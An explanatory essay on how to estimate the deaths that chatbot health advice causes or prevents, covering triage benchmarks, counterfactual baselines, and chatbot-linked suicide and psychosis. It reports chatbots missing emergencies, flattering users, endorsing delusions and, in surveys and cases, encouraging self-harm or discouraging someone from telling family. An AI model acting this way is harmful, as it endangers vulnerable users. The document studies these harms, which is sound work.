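Researchers have decades of studies linking fine particles to death rates, and nothing comparable for medical advice from chatbots. Anyone estimating the deaths from bad advice has to combine several separate pieces of evidence. The most obvious danger is that a chatbot tells somebody with an urgent condition that it can wait. Five quantities determine how many deaths follow such advice:

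deaths = people asking × share with an urgent condition × share wrongly reassured × share who follow the advice × added risk of death from the delay

This total includes people who would have stayed at home anyway. The net effect is the total minus the result of the same calculation for whatever the chatbot replaced.

### An invented example

Suppose that a million people with urgent conditions ask a chatbot what to do. It wrongly reassures 10% of them, they all delay seeking care, and 0.5% of the delays are fatal. That makes 100,000 delays and 500 deaths. Now suppose that without the chatbot 12% would have delayed, because they misjudged their symptoms or found a reassuring web page. That makes 120,000 delays and 600 deaths. So 500 people die after bad AI advice, but there are 100 fewer deaths overall than there would have been without the chatbot. If the two percentages were swapped, 600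 people would die after bad AI advice, and there would be 100 more deaths overall than without the chatbot.

Some of the 100,000 people might have delayed without the chatbot, so its gross harm could be anything from zero, if all of them would have, to all 500 deaths, if none would have.

An error in the number of people asking, or in the risk of delay, changes the size of the net effect but not its sign, as long as the error is the same with and without the chatbot. But the share of people who follow the advice may well differ between the two. Suppose people would otherwise have used a web search that wrongly reassures 12% of them, and that 90% of people act on false reassurance from a chatbot but only 70% act on it from a web page. Then 450 people die with the chatbot and 420 without it, even though the chatbot is wrong less often.

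A gap of two percentage points is also hard to measure. A trial would need about 3,800 people with urgent conditions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Who asks, and how many need urgent care

The easiest part of the estimate is the number of people who ask chatbots for health advice. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the previous year, 29% had used an AI chatbot for information about their physical health, and 16% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. That 16% would be roughly 42 million people, based on West Health's (2026) figure of about 66 million for a quarter of American adults.

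Much less is known about how many people who ask chatbots for health advice have an urgent condition. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. Questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' surgeries are closed. But researchers would have to link conversations to medical records to find out what illness each user turned out to have.

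Tests of chatbots can't fill the gap, because the test designers choose the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. The models' overall accuracy was 89%, but a program that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

### How often chatbots miss an emergency

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public. The test used 60 short cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency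 department now. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Doctors call this under-triage, which means judging a patient's need for care to be less urgent than it is.

Those 64 responses come from only four written cases and two illnesses. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health had no misses in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often it misses real emergencies, since that depends on how common each illness is among its users.

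The format of the test matters too. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the results for the four emergency cases:

| How the models received and answered the cases | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as one of four letters | 17% |
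| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer in free text | 50% |
| Same rewritten message, answer as a single letter | 21% |

In every free-text miss, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as less than an emergency. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the patient hadn't yet given, but the test ended before the patient could reply. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers, many deliberately difficult to classify, rated 20 as safe and did not agree that the asthma case had to go to the emergency department.

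This is good evidence against reading 52% as a general rate of missed emergencies. It doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test. They also used only one of the 16 versions of each case. The models may have given different advice in different formats, so scoring may not explain the whole gap between 21% and 50%.

Hua and colleagues came closer to a real conversation by rebuilding medical consultations as messages in which the patient reveals information in stages. They tested 11 models on 269 messages, 51 of which called for urgent care. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend it for eight of these (15.7%). When given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, it missed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the instruction, the 11 models' miss rates ranged from 5.9% to 86.3%. The two models with the lowest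 rate recommended urgent care to 20% and 27% of the patients who didn't need it.

Such false alarms can also do harm. Hua and colleagues cite research that associates crowded emergency departments with delayed care and worse outcomes, so an over-cautious chatbot could harm patients who never used it, which the chain above does not include.

More recent tests give lower miss rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of the high-risk ones. Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22%. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) includes models released later still:

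| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-5.2 is by far the oldest of the four OpenAI and Anthropic models in this table, but it missed about as few serious cases as the other three. The newer models improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

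A 2% miss rate is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. The patients in MedSafe-Dx are synthetic, and the models receive a tidy summary like one a family doctor might have, in which any symptom not listed is known to be absent. Cortico, which sells clinical software, also set aside cases where the summary didn't settle the right answer. In an audit, reviewers judged 27% of the models' answers unsafe on such cases, against 15% on the cases Cortico kept. AI models wrote the reference answers, and some of those models are also ranked. Even so, miss rates this low from newer models make the 52% for ChatGPT Health a poor guide to chatbots at the end of 2026.

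### What people do with the advice

A chatbot's accuracy and the accuracy of a person using it are different quantities. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked 600 people in Germany without medical training to judge a case in March 2024, using descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Each participant chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then was randomly assigned to read advice from either ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app called Ada, and chose again.

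Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice left it practically unchanged, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after.

The version of ChatGPT in that trial is long out of date, and participants read one prepared answer instead of holding a conversation. The trial also counted avoiding an unnecessary visit as a correct choice, so it doesn't measure missed emergencies. A newer model would probably give better advice, but it is less certain that people would then make better choices, and they can make new mistakes in a conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which people left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice.

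Surveys give some idea of what people do outside experiments. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they later saw a doctor or other provider. That doesn't show whether the chatbot affected their decision, because many of them may have gone anyway.

A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025 came closer to measuring what people would have done without AI. Its question, given in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, was about not seeing a provider "you otherwise would have seen" because of AI's information or advice. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports that 14% of recent users said yes, which it projects to 14 million adults. That implies about 100 million recent users, more than the 66 million who said they had ever used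 an AI tool for health. The larger group may include people who only read AI summaries in search results. 14% of the 66 million would be about 9 million.

Skipping a medical visit may do no harm, since many visits are for problems that clear up by themselves. Among people who had used AI for health information, 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. But 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. These figures are self-reported, and someone whose illness went undetected has no reason to report a bad outcome.

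Individual accounts suggest that chatbot advice can lead people to put off medical care or to seek it. PBS describes an assistant school principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether to take time off for a doctor's appointment or just keep an eye on the problem. *More than Decision Support* (2026) describes a patient who promptly sought care after two chatbots stressed how serious her problem was and recommended an ear examination.

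### Why an error rate is not a death rate

Estimating deaths from an error rate would take several more steps, even if the rate were measured perfectly. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reports that 21 models were good at reaching the final diagnosis in 29 published cases, but that all of them failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of diagnoses to consider. Somebody could quote either result as the models' accuracy.

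Benchmarks that measure potential harm directly are more useful, but they don't count injuries either. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on written questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each of 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in those cases. Depending on the AI system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. In over 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed.

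The 24.6% describes what could happen if a doctor carried out the advice as a complete plan and added nothing, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of patients would come to severe harm. The scoring was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

In an emergency, the risk depends on the illness and the length of the delay. A person with ketoacidosis who waits two days is in far more danger than one who sees a doctor the same afternoon. Some people who are falsely reassured will get worse, change their minds and go to hospital in time. None of the tests above can measure how much false reassurance adds to the risk of death, because they used written cases and had no patients to follow.

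Filling in the chain for the United States shows how much is missing:

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults a year using AI to decide on seeking care | 42 million | 42 million | KFF |
| Share with an urgent condition | 1% | 10% | Guess |
| Share wrongly reassured | 2% | 16% | Cortico Health Technologies; Hua and colleagues |
| Share who follow the advice | 50% | 100% | Guess |
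| Added risk of death from delay | 0.1% | 1% | Guess |
| Deaths after bad advice | about 4 | about 6,700 | |

Neither end of this range is worth quoting as an estimate. The three guesses account for a factor of 200, while the disagreement between benchmarks accounts for a factor of eight. A better benchmark would therefore narrow the range much less than a study that followed users and recorded what happened to them. The range also covers only deaths that follow bad advice, and the calculation doesn't yet subtract those that would have happened without the chatbot.

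### What the chatbot replaces

Tappin argued in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. A different alternative can change whether the effect is a benefit or a harm, as well as its size. Medical researchers are used to this, because the same drug can look beneficial against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment.

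Tappin's main example is a study in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right than people who used a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unacceptable. The study also found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Most people with a personal conflict would probably talk to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side even more readily than a chatbot. Tappin accepts that the study is a good measure of the effect of more or less sycophancy, but it doesn't measure what happens when people turn to a chatbot instead of to each other.

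Tappin says that no alternative is correct for every purpose, but that to judge the effect on society, a chatbot should be compared with whatever people would really have done without it. Tappin acknowledges that the point isn't new, but it is easy to overlook when a study compares a chatbot with only one alternative.

The invented example can show how much the choice matters. The chatbot still wrongly reassures 10% of a million people with urgent conditions, and 0.5% of delays are still fatal. Only the alternative changes:

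| Alternative | Urgent cases missed (invented) | Chatbot's net effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 15% | 250 fewer deaths | Is the chatbot better than people's own judgement? |
| Web search | 12% | 100 fewer deaths | Is it better than looking symptoms up? |
| A doctor | 4% | 300 more deaths | What happens to people who use it instead of getting care? |
| A safer chatbot | 5% | 250 more deaths | How many deaths could a better design prevent? |

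Users would have done different things without the chatbot. If 30% would have had no advice, 50% would have searched the web and 20% would have seen a doctor, the chatbot prevents 65 deaths. If the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%, it causes 30 deaths. So whether the chatbot prevents or causes deaths overall can depend on how many people use it in place of a doctor, even if researchers know every error rate exactly.

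#### No advice

For people who can't get care, the alternative to a chatbot may be their own judgement. In the KFF poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health called the cost of seeing a provider a major reason for doing so, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. The same chatbot could therefore, on average, help poorer users and harm richer ones.

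Chatbots look somewhat more accurate than lay people judging on their own. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Lay people were right 47% to 62% of the time and chatbots 58% to 76%. But the German trial showed that people who see a chatbot's answer don't necessarily become as accurate as the chatbot.

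Wu and colleagues used a similar baseline, doing nothing, in their physician-graded cases. It carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of them, a higher share than for any AI system they evaluated. They conclude that anyone worried about harm from AI should ask "compared with what?" That is reasonable, but doing nothing is an easy standard to beat. A doctor who has already written to a specialist would seldom do nothing just because no AI was available.

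#### Web search

Many people would have typed their symptoms into a search engine. KFF found that 68% of adults had looked for health information that way in the past year, about twice as many as had asked a chatbot. Some would have used social media. A later KFF poll found that cost or the lack of a regular provider leads people to social media for health information about as often as it leads them to AI.

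There is less evidence on whether chatbots or internet searches work better. Tappin describes two experiments that randomly assigned people to explore crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with an internet search, or not at all. Both the chatbot and the search made people's beliefs more accurate, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the two. A later British study with newer chatbots and more topics had the same result. Comparisons with expert-written material were more mixed, and the chatbot did worse in some. These experiments measured beliefs about public questions, so they are only indirect evidence about someone deciding what to do about chest pain.

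#### A doctor

A doctor's advice is the right comparison for the 14% of recent users who told Gallup they had skipped a visit. It would be the wrong comparison for most users, because chatbots mainly seem to supplement care. In the same survey, 59% of recent users had researched a problem with AI before seeing a doctor, and 56% had done so afterwards. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year.

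A doctor would not necessarily have given better advice than a chatbot. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for the kind of case that doctors refer to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but even with its help they scored below many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out appropriate suggestions that the AI had made.

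That study's conditions favoured AI more than a patient's question at home would. A doctor had already examined the patient and written up the relevant facts, and the task was to produce text. At home, the chatbot depends on what a frightened or confused person thinks to mention, and it can't listen to their chest. Hua and colleagues found that when the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time, even when instructed to be safe. But a fair comparison would also include the wait for a doctor, because an appointment two weeks away doesn't help in an emergency.

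#### A safer chatbot

Comparing a chatbot with an improved version of itself concerns the developer's choices, since hardly anybody chooses between a product and a version that doesn't exist yet. This baseline prevents a misuse of Tappin's argument. A company could show that its chatbot saves lives compared with web search, even though a better version would prevent hundreds more deaths. In the invented example, the chatbot prevents 100 deaths compared with web search, and a version with half the error rate would prevent 250 more.

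Instructions meant to make chatbots safer can make some of them less safe. In Hua and colleagues' test, a short instruction that seemed to help GPT-5.5 raised the share of urgent cases that Claude Haiku 4.5 missed from 15.7% to 23.5%, and the share that Gemini Flash Lite missed from 5.9% to 19.6%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had more success with a longer instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs care. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% accuracy, the highest in their study, though they ran that test only once.

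#### Finding out what people would have done

Developers could measure the difference between two versions of a chatbot by randomly assigning users to one or the other, if those users agreed to share what happened afterwards. Outside researchers can sometimes use changes that companies make for their own reasons. Parikh and colleagues suggest studying health before and after a platform alters its safety filters. They compare existing short experiments on AI to studying diet by watching people eat one meal in a laboratory.

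Comparing chatbot use with having no chatbot is harder. Tappin recommends methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people agree to stop using a product for a while. Digital records show when somebody visits fewer websites but not whether they would have phoned a nurse, and people are often wrong about what they would have done.

AI is also becoming part of the alternatives to chatbots. In Gallup's survey, 55% of recent users got health information from AI built into web searches, such as Google's summaries. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for a month and searches the web instead may still be reading answers written by AI.

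## Suicide and psychosis among chatbot users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

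These figures measure distress among users, not harm from ChatGPT. They could be the same whether ChatGPT had made those users worse, helped them or made no difference. To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know how many users would have been suicidal or psychotic without ChatGPT, and they can't learn that from conversations with ChatGPT.

It isn't clear whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people. About 5.2% of American adults report having had serious thoughts of suicide, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, which is 35 times OpenAI's 0.15%. But the two figures can't be compared directly, because the American one covers a whole year and includes thoughts people never told anyone about, while OpenAI's covers one week and only what people typed.

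OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when few users are at risk. Suppose 1,500 out of a million users are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, giving an estimate of 0.23% instead of 0.15%.

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's responses come a little closer to measuring harm. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. As with the triage tests, nobody followed users to see what happened to them.

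### How many users would die by suicide anyway

It is easier to estimate how many chatbot users would die by suicide anyway than how many of these deaths chatbots cause or prevent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* gives a worldwide toll of more than 720,000 suicides a year, or about 9 in every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate and ChatGPT had no effect on them, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT raised or lowered their risk by 1%, there would be about 810 more or fewer deaths a year.

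ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and country, though, and both affect the baseline. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Few of them use ChatGPT and very few die by suicide, so leaving them out raises the rate to nearly 12 per 100,000. Country matters as much. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites World Health Organization figures showing that 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries. Those countries have roughly five-sixths of the world's population, so their rate is about 8 per 100,000, compared with about 14 in rich countries.

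| Suicide rate applied to 900 million users | Expected deaths a year | Effect of a 1% change |
|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income countries, 7.8 per 100,000 | 70,000 | 700 |
| Whole world, 9 per 100,000 | 81,000 | 810 |
| Everyone aged 15 and over, 11.7 per 100,000 | 105,000 | 1,050 |
| United States in 2022, 14.2 per 100,000 | 128,000 | 1,280 |

If users are younger than other adults, the true figure may be lower than the last two rows suggest, at least in countries like the United States, where young people have the lowest suicide rate. The World Health Organization ranks suicide as the third leading cause of death between the ages of 15 and 29, partly because few people that age die of other causes. If people in distress are more likely to use ChatGPT, the true figure would be higher.

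OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once made a similar estimate in public. He started with 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that 10% of those people talked to ChatGPT, and got 1,500 a week, or 78,000 a year. Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?* describes how the number kept circulating online and quotes a clinical psychologist who objects that it "conflates coincidence with causation". The objection is right if somebody presents the 1,500 as deaths that ChatGPT caused, but the number is reasonable as a rough baseline for weekly suicides among ChatGPT users.

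### Why named cases can't reveal a 1% change

Far fewer cases are publicly known. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counts 11 suicides linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed news coverage and found 71 articles about 36 separate cases, including suicide, self-harm and psychosis. More families have since filed wrongful-death suits.

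Chatbots may have caused more than a few dozen deaths, because a case becomes public only if somebody finds the conversations, believes they mattered and tells a journalist or a lawyer. But finding such a conversation doesn't by itself show that a chatbot raised the suicide rate. Tens of thousands of users die by suicide each year, and many of them will have written to ChatGPT about it even if ChatGPT has no effect.

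If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, there would be 81,810 deaths a year instead of 81,000. The attributable fraction among the exposed would be just under 1%, or about one added death for every 100 that would have happened anyway. Individual conversations can still be damning, for instance if a chatbot discouraged somebody from telling their family, and they may help to show that gross harm exists. But nobody can collect the matching cases of people who decided not to die after talking to a chatbot, because there is no death to investigate. A collection of 36 cases is therefore compatible with a net effect of hundreds of extra deaths a year or hundreds fewer.

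The main obstacle to seeing an effect in the totals is uncertainty about the baseline, rather than chance. If the expected number of deaths is 81,000, random variation would usually keep the real number within about 600 of it, so 810 extra deaths would just about stand out. But researchers would need to know the baseline to within a fraction of 1%, and the estimates in the table differ by a factor of nearly two.

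National suicide rates have the same problem. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank, points out that the American suicide rate rose from about 2000, then levelled off and fell slightly after 2018, while chatbots spread. It argues that if chatbots were an important cause of adolescent suicide, "the curves should have moved together."

That argument is evidence against a very large effect. Around 57% of American adults use generative AI for personal purposes, so if using it doubled the risk of suicide, the national rate would have risen by more than half, and it plainly hasn't. But a 1% increase in users' risk would raise the national rate by only about 0.6%. The rate rose by 5% between 2020 and 2022, when hardly anybody had used ChatGPT. Chatbots would have to raise users' risk by nearly 9% to produce a change that large. A smaller effect in either direction could be hidden by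 other things that affect the suicide rate.

### Counting cases of psychosis

Psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and often develop delusions, is harder to count than suicide. A suicide leaves a death certificate, but psychosis may leave no record unless the person gets treatment. "AI psychosis" also isn't a formal diagnosis, and researchers who try to count it don't all define it the same way.

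Two teams have searched medical records. One, in Denmark, looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients, up to June 2025. They found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, most often worsened delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that these are only "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, because nobody routinely asked the patients about chatbots, and people who never reached psychiatric care couldn't appear in the records. But the same notes described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and other such uses probably went unrecorded too. The notes can't show what would have happened to any of the patients without a chatbot.

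The larger study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of all the patients. The reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

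Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients who had a psychotic disorder but used AI in ordinary ways. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more questions about recent behaviour when somebody becomes psychotic for the first time. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but this is weak evidence that the model contributed to them. GPT-4o had a documented tendency to flatter users, but by then far more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of AI psychosis.

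The support group The Human Line Project invited people to report harm. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 of these reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). About half came from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and friends. In total, 102 reports described experiences that fitted delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide.

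These reports show what can go wrong much better than a line in a medical record does. A common pattern was a grandiose belief, or a belief that the AI was conscious, followed by isolation and the breakdown of relationships. But the reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people could have reported something and didn't. The form asked about harm, so people whom a chatbot had helped had no reason to fill it in. Where people gave a date, the trouble had mostly started between April and September 2025. That fits a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but recent events would also have been freshest in people's minds, and the group only began collecting reports in August.

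Only one of these efforts produced a rate for the general population. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked blog readers whether they, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis, without telling them the topic beforehand. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Alexander reports 77 cases from 4,156 readers. If each reader's answer covered about 150 people, the survey covered 623,400 people and found about one case per 8,000, which Alexander rounds to 1 in 10,000 a year.

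Alexander could classify 60 of the cases:

- 19 people had a psychotic illness before they used AI.
- 19 had other major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had picked up strange ideas but weren't clearly psychotic.
- 6 had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic.

Counting only the last group brings the estimate down to 1 in 100,000 a year. Alexander tested the method by asking readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the true rates. This is a good check on the assumption of 150 people, but it doesn't test whether readers can recognise psychosis or know when a friend's breakdown involved a chatbot. Friends also can't tell whether someone would have become ill anyway, and psychosis often begins in young adults with no known history.

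Applied to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the strict estimate comes to 9,000 people a year and the loose one to 90,000. Even the smaller number could be very hard to detect. Rates of first-episode psychosis vary widely between places, but 50 per 100,000 people a year is plausible. At that rate, 450,000 of these users would have a first episode each year with no effect from chatbots, and another 9,000 would raise the total by 2%.

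The last method is to examine the conversations themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed an elaborate story of persecution. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they usually couldn't see whether the user came to believe the story or had believed it already. A delusion that builds over weeks could also look mild in any one conversation.

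Put on a common scale, some of these results look as if they agree:

| Source | Cases per 100,000 | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Aarhus University | 70 | Psychiatric patients, over nearly three years |
| Bergson and colleagues | 13 | Mental health patients, over more than three years |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1 to 10 | Readers' friends, family and co-workers, per year |
| OpenAI | 70 | ChatGPT users, per week |
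| Sharma and colleagues | under 100 | Conversations with Claude |
| Morrin and colleagues | no rate | People who chose to report harm |

The Danish figure of 70 matches OpenAI's 70 by coincidence. The Danish figure counts patients whose notes suggest that a chatbot did harm, including harm other than psychosis. OpenAI's figure counts users who seem psychotic or manic for any reason. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages, but a share of patients and a share of messages could match exactly without either supporting the other.

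### People in crisis seek out chatbots

Several studies have compared chatbot users with non-users, and heavy users tend to be in worse mental health. Harvard Kennedy School summarises a survey of more than 20,000 American adults in which daily AI use was associated with depressive symptoms. This association could reflect reverse causation, meaning that depression leads people to use AI.

There are good reasons to expect people with mental illness to turn to chatbots. Nearly half of American adults with a mental illness had no treatment in 2024, and more than 163 million Americans live in areas with a shortage of mental health professionals, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Chatbots are free and available at any hour. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* also provides some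 direct evidence, describing a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

An invented population shows how badly this can mislead. Out of 100,000 people, 5,000 are in crisis and have a suicide rate of 100 per 100,000 a year. The other 95,000 have a rate of 5 per 100,000. Among people in crisis, 40% use a chatbot for support, compared with 10% of everyone else. The chatbot has no effect on anyone.

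The suicide rate works out to 21.5 per 100,000 among users and 8.2 among non-users, a relative risk of 2.6. A researcher who took this at face value would conclude that the chatbot had caused over 60% of the suicides among its users. But if the chatbot prevented half of the suicides among its users, their rate would still be 31% higher than the non-users', and the chatbot would look dangerous.

Causation can run both ways in the same person. Someone might turn to a chatbot because a delusion is forming, and the chatbot might then strengthen it. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University are comparing patients' chat logs with their illnesses to work out whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. The logs could show the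 order of events, which medical notes rarely do, but not how the illness would have developed without the chatbot.

Researchers can avoid having to compare users with non-users by asking people what a chatbot did to them. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, also described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If that is roughly right, such responses are not rare. But the figure depends on what teenagers counted as encouragement, and it doesn't show how many harmed themselves as a result.

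### Evidence that chatbots help

Reverse causation is much less of a problem in a randomised trial, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. It enrolled 210 people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had unlimited access to Therabot and the other 104 had none, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among Therabot's users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%.

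These percentages compare people with their own earlier condition, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. People tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many then get better without treatment. Only the difference between the two groups measures Therabot's effect.

How much that difference shows is disputed, because the control group was on a waiting list. People on a waiting list may be discouraged by knowing they are getting nothing, or may put off looking for other help because treatment is coming. Therabot's users had something new to do and a reason to expect improvement, so part of the benefit could come from attention and hope, with little due to the therapy itself. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, which discusses a different trial by MIT and OpenAI, makes the related point that a waiting list can't separate the effect of talking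 to any chatbot from the effect of a personal, emotionally meaningful conversation. Østergaard is "not impressed" by the trials of AI therapy so far. The question is still open, and Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) have set out a plan for a review of control groups in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial with a tougher comparison, testing an AI therapy tool against digital workbooks with fixed exercises. People used the AI tool more, but depression and anxiety did not differ statistically significantly overall between the groups. The two trials tested different products, so the choice of control group may not be the only reason their results differ.

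As with health advice, either control group can be appropriate, depending on what people would otherwise do. A waiting list is a fairly good stand-in for the many people who would get no care, and workbooks are a better one for those who would have found another kind of self-help. Critics who dismiss the Therabot trial because of its waiting list are asking whether the therapy has an effect beyond that of attention. For a count of people helped and harmed, it doesn't matter much whether people improved because of the exercises or the attention they received.

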